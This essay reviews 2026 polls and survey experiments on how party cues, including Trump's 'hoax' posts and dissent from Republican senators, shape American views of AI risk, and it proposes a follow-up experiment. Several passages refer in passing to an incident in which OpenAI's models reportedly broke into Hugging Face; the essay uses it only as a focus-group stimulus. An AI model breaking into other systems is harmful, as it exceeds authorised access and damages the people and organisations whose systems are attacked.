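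Trump was also losing support among Republicans. *Poll: Trump's approval hits a new low of 33%* (Strength In Numbers, 2026), based on a monthly survey with the polling firm Verasight, reports that his net approval (the share who approve minus the share who disapprove) among Republicans and those who lean Republican fell from +54 in August to +43 in September. About 5 or 6 in every 100 switching from approval to disapproval would produce that drop. The report suggests that the reasons include the war in Iran, petrol prices and Trump's promise of $5,000 to every adult. Republicans who are losing confidence in Trump are presumably less likely to take his word on AI. Some may also stop calling themselves Republicans, which would leave a smaller, more loyal group whose answers are closer to Trump's views.

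Finally, Trump may have been responding to public opinion, since Republicans had apparently become less worried about the pace of AI by late July. But his position was a poor match for what most voters wanted. Stagwell's *September Harvard Caps / Harris Poll* (2026) reported that 74% of voters favoured a bipartisan agency to regulate AI and that two-thirds put safe use ahead of competition with China. Only 37% approved of how Trump was managing AI, compared with 42% for his overall performance. Public opinion better explains the positions of the Republican senators who disagreed with him.

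### The reputations of OpenAI and Anthropic

Reputation scores for AI companies allow a comparison over two years instead of two weeks. In the Axios Harris poll, Republicans scored OpenAI 1 index point higher than Democrats did in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, while the parties differed by only 1 point on Anthropic. Axios also reported widening partisan gaps for TikTok, Nvidia, Meta and X. Among the best-known brands in America, Anthropic ranked 15th overall and OpenAI 68th.

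Trump embraced the AI industry after returning to office, and OpenAI's figures show that Republicans came to rate the company much better than Democrats did. This fits the idea that people follow party cues, and Axios suggests that Trump's support may be reassuring Republicans. But the gap would also have widened if Republicans' views had not changed and Democrats had turned against the company, and Axios describes Democrats as having become more sceptical of AI firms.

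Republicans did not rate Anthropic much lower than Democrats did, even though the administration had attacked the company for months. This seems to be evidence against the idea that Republicans took their cue from Trump, but perhaps few people outside Washington had heard about the dispute over military safeguards.

The same figure could also reflect a large effect. John Gerzema, the head of The Harris Poll, says every AI firm in the ranking except Anthropic has shifted to the right. If Anthropic would otherwise have shifted as far as OpenAI, its gap would now be about 12 points, and the quarrel with Trump may have removed 11 of them. Some Democrats may have warmed to a company that stood up to him, which would fit its high overall rank. Deciding between these explanations would require Anthropic's scores from each party before and after the quarrel.

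A public figure has changed how the parties see a technology company before. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) notes that Democrats and Republicans switched places in their views of Twitter after Elon Musk bought it and renamed it X. Unlike Trump with ChatGPT, Musk owned the platform and could change what people saw on it, so users were reacting to more than a political signal.

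Age may also explain part of OpenAI's widening gap, as it may for concern about AI in general. In the Axios Harris poll, 42% of Generation Z, the youngest adults, thought AI would harm job opportunities and wages for people like them, compared with 33% of millennials.

Opinions of AI companies are also a poor measure of how dangerous people think AI is. A Republican can admire OpenAI as a successful American business and still think its products are advancing too quickly.

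## Experiments with arguments that carry no party label

Unlike the September polls, an experiment can separate the effect of a message from that of other events. Researchers randomly choose who reads the message, so other news affects readers and non-readers equally. Several teams have run such experiments with messages about AI that carried no party label. Their results show how far an argument alone can change people's views, which is the baseline needed to measure what a party label adds.

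### What random assignment adds and what it gives up

If a poll finds that people who read Dario Amodei's essay worry more about AI than people who didn't, the essay may have worried them, or worried people may have been more likely to read it. Asking the same people twice only partly solves this problem. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience before and after a Harvard book talk. Any change over one evening probably came from the talk, but these people had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group to show how much answers drift when people are asked about the same subject again.

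Random assignment avoids these problems because it makes large groups similar in party, age, earlier worry and even traits nobody measured, as long as the same kinds of people finish the survey in each group.

These experiments are less realistic, however. An experimenter pays people to read the message, so nearly everyone receives it and the result mostly reflects what John Zaller's model calls acceptance. If a text changes the answers of 6 readers in 100 but only a third of the public would see it, the national effect is about 2 percentage points. On the other hand, people may hear the same message fifty times outside the experiment, while most experiments deliver it once.

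### A politician with no party

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested what happens when a politician talks about AI and jobs. Their preregistered experiment ran from 10 October to 4 November 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy.

1. Each person answered questions about their politics, their knowledge of AI and automation, and what they expected these technologies to do to jobs.
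2. They then read one of three short statements by a fictitious politician, or no statement, as chance decided. The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The balanced one combined the two.
3. Those who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue.
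4. Everyone was asked whether politicians should intervene, and could give arguments and choose policies from a list of nine.
5. They could then pick one of three petitions, which matched the three statements, or none. At the end, a link took them to the petition on Change.org, where they could actually sign it.

Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how many percentage points each statement shifted the answers. An asterisk marks changes that could easily be due to chance.

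| Outcome | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses as an argument | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Would sign any of the petitions | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8* |
| Would sign the optimistic petition | −1.3* | −3.4 | −0.9* |
| Would sign the balanced petition | +0.6* | +1.3* | +0.8* |
| Would sign the pessimistic petition | −2.3 | −1.4* | +0.9* |

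The margin of error on the first row is about 2.5 points, compared with about 9 points for a change among Republicans between two YouGov polls, so an experiment can detect effects that the September polls would have missed.

The statements had less influence on which policies people chose. All three, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for constraints on big technology companies, redistribution and training. A politician can apparently persuade people that something should be done about AI without persuading them to favour a particular policy.

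The results look rather different across the three countries, although the paper describes them as similar. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy, 6.3 in the United States and 2.7 in Germany. The difference between Italy and Germany is about 8 points, with a margin of error of about 6, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, someone who compares enough pairs of countries and outcomes will eventually find a large difference by chance.

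Some people quit at the questions about the statement, and they tended to be younger, poorer and less educated. The group that read nothing didn't have to answer those questions. When the researchers reweighted the data to correct for this, the effects became slightly stronger. When they also excluded people who had made several mistakes, the petition effects roughly doubled. The second check is less convincing because it compares careful readers with a group that was not screened for care.

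### Whether politicising AI lowers mobilisation and polarisation

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI makes people less willing to act and reduces polarisation. They offer this as a reason why parties had said so little about AI. A party that wants to divide voters and mobilise its supporters would gain little from an issue on which political speeches push people towards the middle.

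The evidence on mobilisation is a fall in willingness to sign after the optimistic and balanced statements, mainly among people who had no clear view of AI's effect on jobs beforehand. The statements also tended to weaken existing beliefs. For example, the optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had started out pessimistic.

They measure polarisation with a simple index:

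polarisation = 4 × share who are optimistic × share who are pessimistic

The index equals 1 if people divide evenly between the two extremes and 0 if either extreme has nobody. Before reading anything, about 16% of those who expressed a view on AI and jobs were optimistic and 52% were pessimistic, which gives 4 × 0.16 × 0.52 ≈ 0.33. Only about 3% of the sample later signed a petition on Change.org. Of those, 12% signed the optimistic petition and 36% the pessimistic one, so the index falls to about 0.17.

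The researchers estimate that that fall also occurred among people who had read no statement, so much of it is unrelated to hearing a politician. It partly reflects the difference between holding an opinion privately and signing one's name to it. The few who sign a petition are also unlikely to resemble everyone else. When the researchers looked at willingness to sign within the survey, the optimistic statement lowered the index by 0.037 and the balanced one by 0.095, while the pessimistic one raised it by 0.013.

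The pessimistic statement, which most resembles what Bernie Sanders and other critics of the industry have been saying, is therefore an exception to both conclusions. It made people want more intervention and did not make them less willing to sign. The other two statements reduced willingness to sign most clearly in the United States, by about 5 points each. In Germany and Italy the falls were between 1 and 3 points and could be due to chance.

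A bigger problem is that the index ignores party affiliation. If every optimist were a Republican and every pessimist a Democrat, it would have the same value as if both parties had the same mix of optimists and pessimists. The 20-point swing in Pew's partisan gap could therefore have happened without changing such an index.

The politician in the experiment also had no party or opponent, so readers could not tell from the statements which position their own side held. Most Americans could not have learned this from the news either, since the fieldwork ended just before the 2024 election and almost two years before Trump called AI catastrophe a hoax. The experiment shows the effect of hearing a politician discuss AI before the parties have taken sides, but it is weak evidence about the effect afterwards.

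Another possible explanation for the petition results is reassurance rather than political fatigue. Each statement promised that the government would act, so some readers may have felt less need to sign. This explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because the pessimistic statement made a promise too, but alarm about jobs may have cancelled out the reassurance.

People on the left, right and centre did not differ significantly in how they responded, as one would expect if people learn from arguments. This suggests that the same argument can move both sides of American politics in the same direction when it is not associated with either one.

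### Beliefs about AI move more than policy preferences

Longer texts can have larger effects. In May 2024 another group of researchers showed Americans mock news articles of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI. Both articles covered the same subjects, including jobs, health care, public safety and education. A control group of 1,330 people saw only a definition of AI, while 829 read about benefits and 877 about risks. The table shows how each group of readers differed from the control group on scales from 1 to 7.

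| Outcome | After reading about benefits | After reading about risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have positive effects on jobs, health and so on | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No clear change | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand the problems before releasing more AI | No clear change | +0.31 |

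The article on risks also made people a little less confident that science solves more problems than it creates. Each article combined several arguments, so the experiment can't show which of them changed people's views. The researchers reported effects only for the sample as a whole, so the results don't show whether Republicans and Democrats responded differently. They left it to later studies to test messages attributed to a political party.

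The survey removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article, so its impatient members stayed in. If impatient people think differently about AI, this would distort the comparison. The distortion would be in the same direction for both articles, but the articles moved opinion in opposite directions, so it can't account for most of the effect.

Shorter messages have had smaller effects. In an older experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Americans who read a sentence about social progress were more supportive of AI than those who read one about AI's dangers, but the gap in support for developing it was only 4 points (59% to 55%). Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference.

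Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans on a narrower subject, AI's effect on the environment. Some read that AI could greatly reduce the energy that buildings use. Others read that putting AI into every Google search would take as much electricity as Ireland consumes. The first text raised belief that AI would be good for the environment by 20.5 points on a scale from −100 to 100, and the second lowered it by 29.4 points.

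Effects on other opinions were smaller. The negative text raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points and made people 10.5 points more negative about AI's effect on humanity. The positive text lowered support for regulation by 4.2 points, which could be chance, but raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points. The positive text was about energy use in buildings, a subject close to that subsidy. Messages seem to move opinion most on the exact point they make. Some of the largest effects may be people repeating what they had just read.

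### Warnings of catastrophe

None of those messages was mainly about AI destroying humanity, the idea Trump called a hoax. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments on that subject, conducted in 2024 with 10,800 American and British participants. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, while others read headlines about present harms such as bias, headlines about AI's benefits, or no headlines at all.

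Headlines about existential risk probably make people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. They raised ratings on a five-point scale by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third study, the increase was 0.31, but it could have been due to chance after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests.

The experiments mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as some critics of the AI companies argue. They found no consistent evidence that it does. Even people who had just read about extinction worried more about present harms. This suggests that a senator who warns about superintelligence does not make voters care less about jobs or misinformation, at least not straight away.

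Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans a packet of articles on severe risks, labelled "Doomsday". Afterwards, these readers had a less positive view of AI's impact on society and less confidence in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if views of AI's impact had changed than if they had not, and about 37 times more likely in the case of safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, which is close to the main worry in such articles. The group was small, and the questions about control differed before and after the reading, which makes a change harder to detect. The comparison also used the same people's answers before and after reading, rather than a control group, so some of them may have guessed what the researchers expected.

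People can believe a warning without acting on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. They work for advocacy and campaign organisations and believe the danger is real, so they had little reason to want this finding. The result also fits the poll in which most voters who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two issues.

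### Whether the messenger matters

Brodeur and colleagues also varied the source of their texts. Half the readers of each text learned that the information came from a scientific study or a scientist, and half that it came from a news article. This hardly mattered. The positive text raised belief in AI's environmental benefits by 20.4 points when it cited science and by 20.7 when it cited the news. For the negative text, the falls were 28.4 and 30.4 points. The source made a significant difference to only one of many outcomes, people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge, and one result out of many is roughly what chance would produce. (One sentence in the paper's discussion implies that the messenger did matter, but a "not" seems to be missing.)

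Sources may still matter in other cases. Both versions reported the same research, and few people see scientists and journalists as opponents in the way they see the two parties. A fairer test of political influence would compare sources that one group trusts and another distrusts.

Focus groups from the summer of 2026 suggest that such differences exist. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down to show how they feel about what they are hearing.

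In the first round, in late July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the leaders' warnings with an account of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Conservatives who had thought the warnings were scaremongering now found them plausible.

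If this is right, it counts against the idea that a warning persuades people because the speaker seems to be acting against their own interest. It would also mean that Amodei's appeal in September was less useful for reaching Republicans than the incident he described. It is consistent with Trippenbach and colleagues' suggestion that people need something concrete before they can take a strange danger seriously.

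But the groups can't show that the incident changed conservatives' minds. Engagious doesn't report how many people took part, and even a random sample of 20 conservatives would have a margin of error of about 22 points. The script also changed in other ways. The August version included an acknowledgement that the risk sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, which participants received better. Participants also heard one another's reactions, so one persuasive or frightened person could have swayed a whole group.

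Small groups are better for learning how people reason and which words put them off. Conservative participants grudgingly accepted specific measures, such as government testing and a kill switch, but disliked the idea of "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that the rules would work, and one woman asked who was "regulating the regulators". In the first round, participants supported the proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A pollster could test each of these observations with a survey question put to a representative sample.

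FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes research that combined these methods, using interviews, a type of focus group, and survey experiments with a nationally representative sample. It involved 8,255 people in all. The same approach would suit the Hugging Face finding. Researchers could give 400 conservatives the company leaders' warnings and another 400 the account of the incident, and keep the rest of the script identical. A difference of more than about 7 percentage points in the share who were worried would be hard to attribute to chance.

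### How large the effects are and how long they last

The experiments used different scales, so the table gives each effect as a percentage of the full length of its scale. This allows only a rough comparison of size, because answers may be more spread out on one scale than on another. All four rows show the effects of negative messages.

| Message | Change in beliefs about AI's effects or capabilities | Change in support for government action | Later check |
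|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic statement (Battiston and colleagues) | Not comparable | 6.7% | No effect found after about two months |
| Mock news article on risks | 13.3% | 3.5% | None |
| Text on AI's energy use (Brodeur and colleagues) | 14.7% | 2.7% | None |
| Extinction headlines (Hoes and Gilardi) | 6–7% | Not among the main results | None |

In the two experiments that measured both beliefs and support for regulation, beliefs moved about four or five times as far. An official who makes people much more worried about AI may therefore gain only a little support for new rules. Part of the reason could be that many people already want regulation, but support still had room to grow. In the energy experiment, the control group averaged about 42 on a scale that goes up to 100.

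Negative messages also tended to have larger effects than positive ones. This might mean that reassurance from politicians influences people less than warnings do. But the texts differed in strength and breadth. For example, the positive text about energy was mostly about buildings, while the negative one was about AI in general.

Only Battiston and colleagues surveyed their participants again later. They reached 2,991 of them in December 2024 and January 2025 and found no remaining differences between the groups, either in demand for intervention or in support for any policy. At that sample size, the margin of error on a comparison between two groups is about 5 points, so the follow-up would probably have detected the 6.7-point effect if it had lasted in full, but could easily have missed an effect half that size. Between the two surveys, Trump also won an election and Germany's government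 collapsed, which may have made participants forget a short statement.

Reading one text once is a poor model of a president's influence, because Trump returned to the subject repeatedly. Brodeur and colleagues call for research on repeated exposure, and Hou and colleagues point out that effects too small to see in one sitting could build up over time. None of these experiments repeated its message over days or weeks, so they don't show whether an opinion that fades after one reading would last if people kept hearing the message.

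## Experiments that name the party or person speaking

Researchers measure the effect of a politician's name by showing two groups the same message and telling only one group who is speaking. They have done this for many policies, and the effects range from slight to very large. No one seems to have published such an experiment on Trump's claim that AI catastrophe is a hoax, or on Bernie Sanders's warnings about superintelligence. In the closest experiments on AI, researchers named other sources or measured something other than fear of AI.

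### Named sources in studies of AI policy

Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, randomly varied the content and source of messages about AI and measured support for regulating AI. Their preregistered experiment was part of a representative American survey. Varying both is useful because a speaker may be persuasive on only one side of an argument. For example, a Republican who criticises AI companies might change more minds than one who praises them.

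Their abstract describes this design but gives no results. The messages covered racial bias in automated decisions, the automation of jobs, and the social effects of large language models (the systems behind chatbots). These subjects were prominent in the news in 2022 and 2023, before the parties had clear positions on AI, and none of them involves AI causing a catastrophe.

Other studies find party differences that look like the effect of cues but may not be. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of the Democrats in the United States and the Greens in Germany were more likely than other parties' supporters to want AI output moderated. The researchers think people were taking cues from their parties, whose leaders hold similar views. But the study didn't vary any cues, so the parties could equally have adopted opinions that their supporters already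 held.

A poll can also name a politician without measuring the effect of the name. The advocacy group Demand Progress told 747 Democrats in *Preemption polling toplines final* (2025) that Trump and some Republicans were the main people behind a bill to block state AI laws. Of those Democrats, 71% wanted Democratic leaders to oppose the bill and 14% wanted them to support it. Some of that opposition may have been a reaction against Trump, but every Democrat polled saw his name, so there was no comparison group to measure this.

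### Telling people that ChatGPT is biased

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on what happens when people learn that an AI system favours the other party. The experiment ran in December 2025 and January 2026 with 2,144 Americans.

1. The researchers chose people who believed at least one of six claims that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves.
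2. They randomly divided these people into four groups. One saw a blank screen, and another read that AI has biases that its makers try to correct. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. One of these warnings also described the possible political ties of OpenAI's Sam Altman and showed him with a politician from that party. Democrats saw him with Trump, and Republicans saw him with Nancy Pelosi, a former Democratic speaker of the House.
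3. Everyone then had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which had instructions to change their minds while remaining truthful.
4. Afterwards they rated their agreement with the claim again, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Text before the conversation | Average fall in agreement | Loss of persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 points | – |
| Warning that ChatGPT favours the other party | 0.93 points | 23% |
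| Same warning, with Altman's ties and photograph | 0.86 points | 28% |

The 28% is the difference between the first and last rows as a share of the first:

(1.20 − 0.86) ÷ 1.20 ≈ 28%

The true figure could plausibly be from 16% to 40%. Altman's photograph may have added nothing, since the two warnings had such similar results. Both warnings weakened persuasion more than the note about bias in general, which suggests that people minded bias against their own party in particular. Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly.

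The warning also reduced the share of people who completely changed their minds, from 34% to 22%. People who saw the stronger warning wrote more to the chatbot and argued with it more, so the warning seems to have made them defend their beliefs.

This experiment tested the effect of an attack on AI's credibility as a source of information, which is different from a view of AI risk. The conversations were about economics, and someone can think ChatGPT is biased without thinking it is dangerous, or the reverse. The closest measure of a general attitude was trust in AI chatbots to give reliable information. The stronger warning lowered this trust by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect.

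The warnings about ChatGPT relate more loosely to the argument about catastrophe. If Trump's and David Sacks's attacks on the company heads' motives had the same effect as those warnings, Dario Amodei's essay would lose some of its influence on Republicans but keep most of it. But people may judge a chief executive differently from a chatbot, and an attack by a president may have more effect than a paragraph in a survey.

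### Quotations without names and candidates with parties

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, asked Americans about statements by Pope Leo XIV, Senator Josh Hawley, Altman, the investor Marc Andreessen and Sacks. Respondents did not see the names, so the study measured opinions of the statements but not the speakers' influence on those opinions. Toscano and Stone work with the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has campaigned against federal preemption of state AI laws.

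The pope's appeal to AI developers to "cultivate moral discernment" drew the most agreement, at 60%, followed by Hawley's charge that AI works against "the working man", at 44%. 38% agreed with Altman's hopes for scientific progress, 35% with Sacks's call to remove red tape, and 32% with Andreessen's description of AI as possibly civilisation's best creation. Another 31% disagreed with Andreessen.

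The statements differ in subject and strength as well as in their attitude to AI, so the results don't show that voters prefer critics of AI to its supporters. It is also much easier to agree that engineers should have morals than that AI is a moral obligation. Showing the names to a random half of respondents would have tested whether knowing the speaker changes people's responses. Democrats might well have liked Hawley's statement less if they had known a Republican made it.

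The same survey did include an experiment with party labels. Toscano and Stone asked people whether they would be more or less likely to vote for a candidate in their district. They randomly assigned the candidate a party, Democrat or Republican, and one of three policies to support: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants to supply data centres.

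Supporting liability helped candidates of both parties with their own party's voters. Supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates in the most Republican states, where voters of both parties reacted badly to it, but not in more competitive or Democratic states. So a Republican label did not protect candidates there from the effects of an unpopular position on AI, even among Republican voters.

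The difference between states is weaker evidence than the effect of the policies, because researchers can't randomly assign people to states. The sample was also small for comparing states. Three policies, two candidate parties, two kinds of voter and three kinds of state make 36 combinations. With nearly 6,200 respondents, each combination has about 170 people on average, which gives a margin of error of about 7.5 points for a single percentage. Toscano and Stone warn against taking people's stated voting intentions too literally. The label named a party but not Trump, who supports preemption, so the experiment can't show whether Republican voters would have accepted the policy from him.

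### How far a party's or a president's name can move opinion

The largest effects come from experiments that attach opposing labels to the same short proposal. In one by Politico and Public First, described in Newsmax's *Poll: Party Label Drives Voters More Than Policy* (2025), pollsters showed Trump and Kamala Harris voters hypothetical policies, randomly crediting each either to Democrats or to Trump and Republicans. Support differed by 20 to 30 points depending on the label. When the pollsters credited Trump with a plan to forgive student loans, half of Republicans supported it, nearly the same share as among Democrats.

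Voters in both parties supported a 10% income tax cut even when Democrats proposed it, so Newsmax goes too far in concluding that only the party label mattered. None of the policies it describes concerned AI.

Comparing two opposing labels makes the influence of each look larger than it is. Suppose 45% of Trump voters support a policy when they aren't told who proposed it, 57% when told Trump did and 32% when told Democrats did. Support differs by 25 points between the two labels, but Trump's name adds only 12. The other 13 come from voters turning against a policy because Democrats proposed it. An experiment without an unlabelled version can't separate these effects, and both could influence views on AI.

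Because Trump had supported both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope could truthfully attribute either position to him in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019). Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told he supported, especially strong Republicans, those who approved of him and those who knew little about politics. People who know little about politics rarely hear a president's message outside an experiment, so the result probably overstates his influence on them.

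These experiments measure opinions about policies, whereas a claim that AI danger is a hoax is about facts. Bisgaard and Slothuus (2018), in *Partisan Elites as Culprits?*, studied factual beliefs by combining a randomised experiment with repeated interviews with the same people. They found that messages from party leaders substantially affected how well each party's supporters thought the economy was doing. Party leaders could have even more influence on beliefs about superintelligence, which people can't check against their own bills and wages.

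Cues in actual news reports seem to be much weaker. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, took 70 articles about political proposals and made a copy of each without the party cues. In survey experiments with 12,177 Americans, the cues had mostly modest effects on what readers thought of the proposals.

### Why the effects vary so much

Real articles usually describe a policy in detail, and the party's position may be vague or come several paragraphs down. A one-line proposal with a party label gives readers little else to go on. This explanation fits *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and McKay, 2026), which tested whether people rely on party cues because they lack information or because they don't think hard enough. According to NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party*, clear information about a policy weakened the influence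 of party cues, but encouraging people to think harder made no measurable difference.

Arguments do not necessarily weaken cues from party leaders. In a 2023 experiment, Tappin, Berinsky and Rand tested 48 arguments on 24 policy issues with about 4,500 Americans. They told some participants, chosen at random, that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite side from the argument. The leader's cue often moved opinion more than the argument did. But the arguments were about as persuasive with the cue as without it, which suggests that people treated the two as separate pieces of information.

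In an invented example, an account of the Hugging Face attack raises the share of Republicans who worry about AI by 6 points, and Trump's dismissal lowers it by 10. If the effects add up, the share falls by 4 points among Republicans who receive both. If Trump's dismissal made them disregard the account, the share would fall by 10 points. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's results support the assumption that the effects add up. A fall in Republican concern after the "hoax" posts would therefore not show that the companies' warnings had failed, because concern might have fallen further without them.

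These results are hard to reconcile completely. If the effects of arguments and cues add up independently, it is not obvious why information should weaken a cue. One possible explanation is that a description of a policy helps people work out whether they like it, so they need less guidance from a party, while an argument against the policy gives them another reason to oppose it but doesn't replace that guidance. People who already understand the policy may then respond less to a cue, however many arguments they hear.

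In three survey experiments reported in *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, Robison found that people were significantly less likely to follow their party when they learned that its position was due to lobbyists and campaign donors. Each side of the AI argument accuses the other of financial motives. If Robison's result applies to AI, reports about Trump's shares in technology companies could weaken his influence on Republicans even without new evidence about the technology.

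Trump's AI posts differ from the typical cue in Skytte's articles because news stories about them often reported only his position. A headline that the president calls AI catastrophe a hoax is simple, unambiguous and almost free of technical detail, so its effect could be larger than Skytte's average. A long report that also described the Hugging Face attack would probably have an effect closer to that average.

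### When a president and his party's lawmakers disagree

Several Republican senators said in September 2026 that the danger was real. Their dissent could reduce Trump's influence, but experiments give only limited support for this.

A national survey experiment published in 2020 tested how far people follow a leader whose own party is divided. Republicans read about a policy that Trump supported, and Democrats read about one that Barack Obama supported. Each policy went against the party's traditional position. Some people also learned that members of Congress from their party opposed the policy, and others read strong arguments against it.

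Republicans followed Trump about as much whether or not Republicans in Congress opposed him. Democrats followed Obama less when other Democrats disagreed, but his support still had a sizeable effect. The extra information did not make supporters of either party much less likely to follow their leader. But conservative Republicans who were not told Trump's position supported the policy less if they read the reasons against it.

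The invented figures used earlier to illustrate Zaller's model may therefore exaggerate the effect of dissent. They were based on the assumption that anyone who accepted both Trump's message and the senators' would stay worried, but many Republicans in this experiment received both messages and still sided with Trump.

A separate Politico/Public First experiment compared Trump's endorsement of a bill with endorsements from other Republican lawmakers. Trump's increased support among his followers more, on some measures by more than twice as much, according to Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes*. WJBC reported that the typical Trump voter would pay about $65 more a month in taxes for a policy Trump backed. These payments were hypothetical, so they are a better guide to the relative strength of endorsements than to what voters would really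 spend.

Yet lawmakers may have more influence over how dangerous people think something is. *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* describes an experiment in which people received misinformation about vaccines and, in some cases, a correction attributed to Democratic or Republican leaders. The misinformation made people in both parties think vaccines were more harmful. The correction reduced that belief only if it came from their own party's leaders. If beliefs about AI work similarly, Thom Tillis's statement that the danger is "not a hoax" could persuade Republicans who would dismiss the same words from a Democrat. However, the correction reassured people, and a warning like Tillis's may work differently.

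Trump may also have less influence over Republicans on AI than he had in the older experiments. His approval among Republicans was falling in September 2026, and Barber and Pope found that those who approved of him were the most likely to follow him. The senators could also point to a recent event. But most people have probably thought less about superintelligence than about trade or government spending, so they may have fewer opinions of their own and resist him less. A reasonable guess is that the dissent reduced Trump's influence a little, mainly among Republicans who were already losing confidence in him.

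Politicians who break with their party may also change how people see their opponents, even if nobody changes their mind about AI. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Americans talked with a chatbot that was aligned with either their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them. When a chatbot from the other side agreed with them, they felt warmer towards that side and thought its supporters' views were closer to their own. When a chatbot from their own side disagreed, they felt less warmly towards their own side. Their opinions hardly changed.

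A Democrat who hears Tillis warn about AI might likewise conclude that Republicans are less hostile to safety rules than she had thought. That could make her more willing to support a bipartisan bill, even if her view of the danger stayed the same. But the participants had a conversation with a chatbot, which is a much stronger experience than hearing one sentence from a senator on the news.

### Registered trials without results

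A public registry of economists' experiments lists two trials on AI and politics. Neither names a politician, and neither had posted results by late October 2026.

Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, asks people to think about their economic or cultural identity before they answer questions about AI. A third group skips this step. Participants then divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different consequences of AI, and state their views on policies such as job retraining and national security. The trial was due to finish on 1 November. It could show whether a politician who presents AI as a threat to workers would get a different response from one who presents it as a threat to a way of life. With 600 to 800 participants, the trial can reliably detect only differences between two groups of at least about a quarter of a standard deviation, and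 several effects in experiments on AI messages have been smaller than that.

Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned to show each of 1,500 people one of three videos, about technology replacing workers, technology helping workers, or an unrelated idea in economics. The outcomes include expectations about jobs and support for regulating AI. The experiment could show whether beliefs about jobs change which policies people want, which surveys of existing beliefs can't do. Fieldwork was scheduled to end on 27 June, almost three months before the "hoax" posts.

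### The missing experiment

A useful experiment would give people identical statements about AI catastrophe and vary only the name of the speaker. It should not invent positions for real politicians, because false quotations mislead participants and many participants would not believe them. Trump called the danger a hoax, but he also told the United Nations that "we have to be careful". Researchers could therefore truthfully attribute either a dismissal or a call for caution to him, much as Barber and Pope did with other issues.

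| Group | Text | Named speaker | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing about AI | None | Baseline |
| B | AI catastrophe is a hoax | None | With A: the dismissal itself |
| C | AI catastrophe is a hoax | Trump | With B: Trump's name |
| D | The same, then a reply that the danger is real | Trump, then a Republican senator | With C: dissent within the party |
| E | People have to be careful with AI | None | With A: the call for caution itself |
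| F | People have to be careful with AI | Trump | With E: Trump's name on the other side |
| G | People have to be careful with AI | Sanders | With E: Sanders's name |

If Republicans follow Trump, group C should be less worried than B, and F less worried than E. If they react against the left, G should be less worried than E. If Democrats react against Trump, those in C should be more worried than those in B. Any difference between D and C could reflect both the senator's argument and the senator's party, so another group should read the same reply without a name.

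The researchers would need a large sample because these effects may be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups, when about half of people are worried, they would need this many in each:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570

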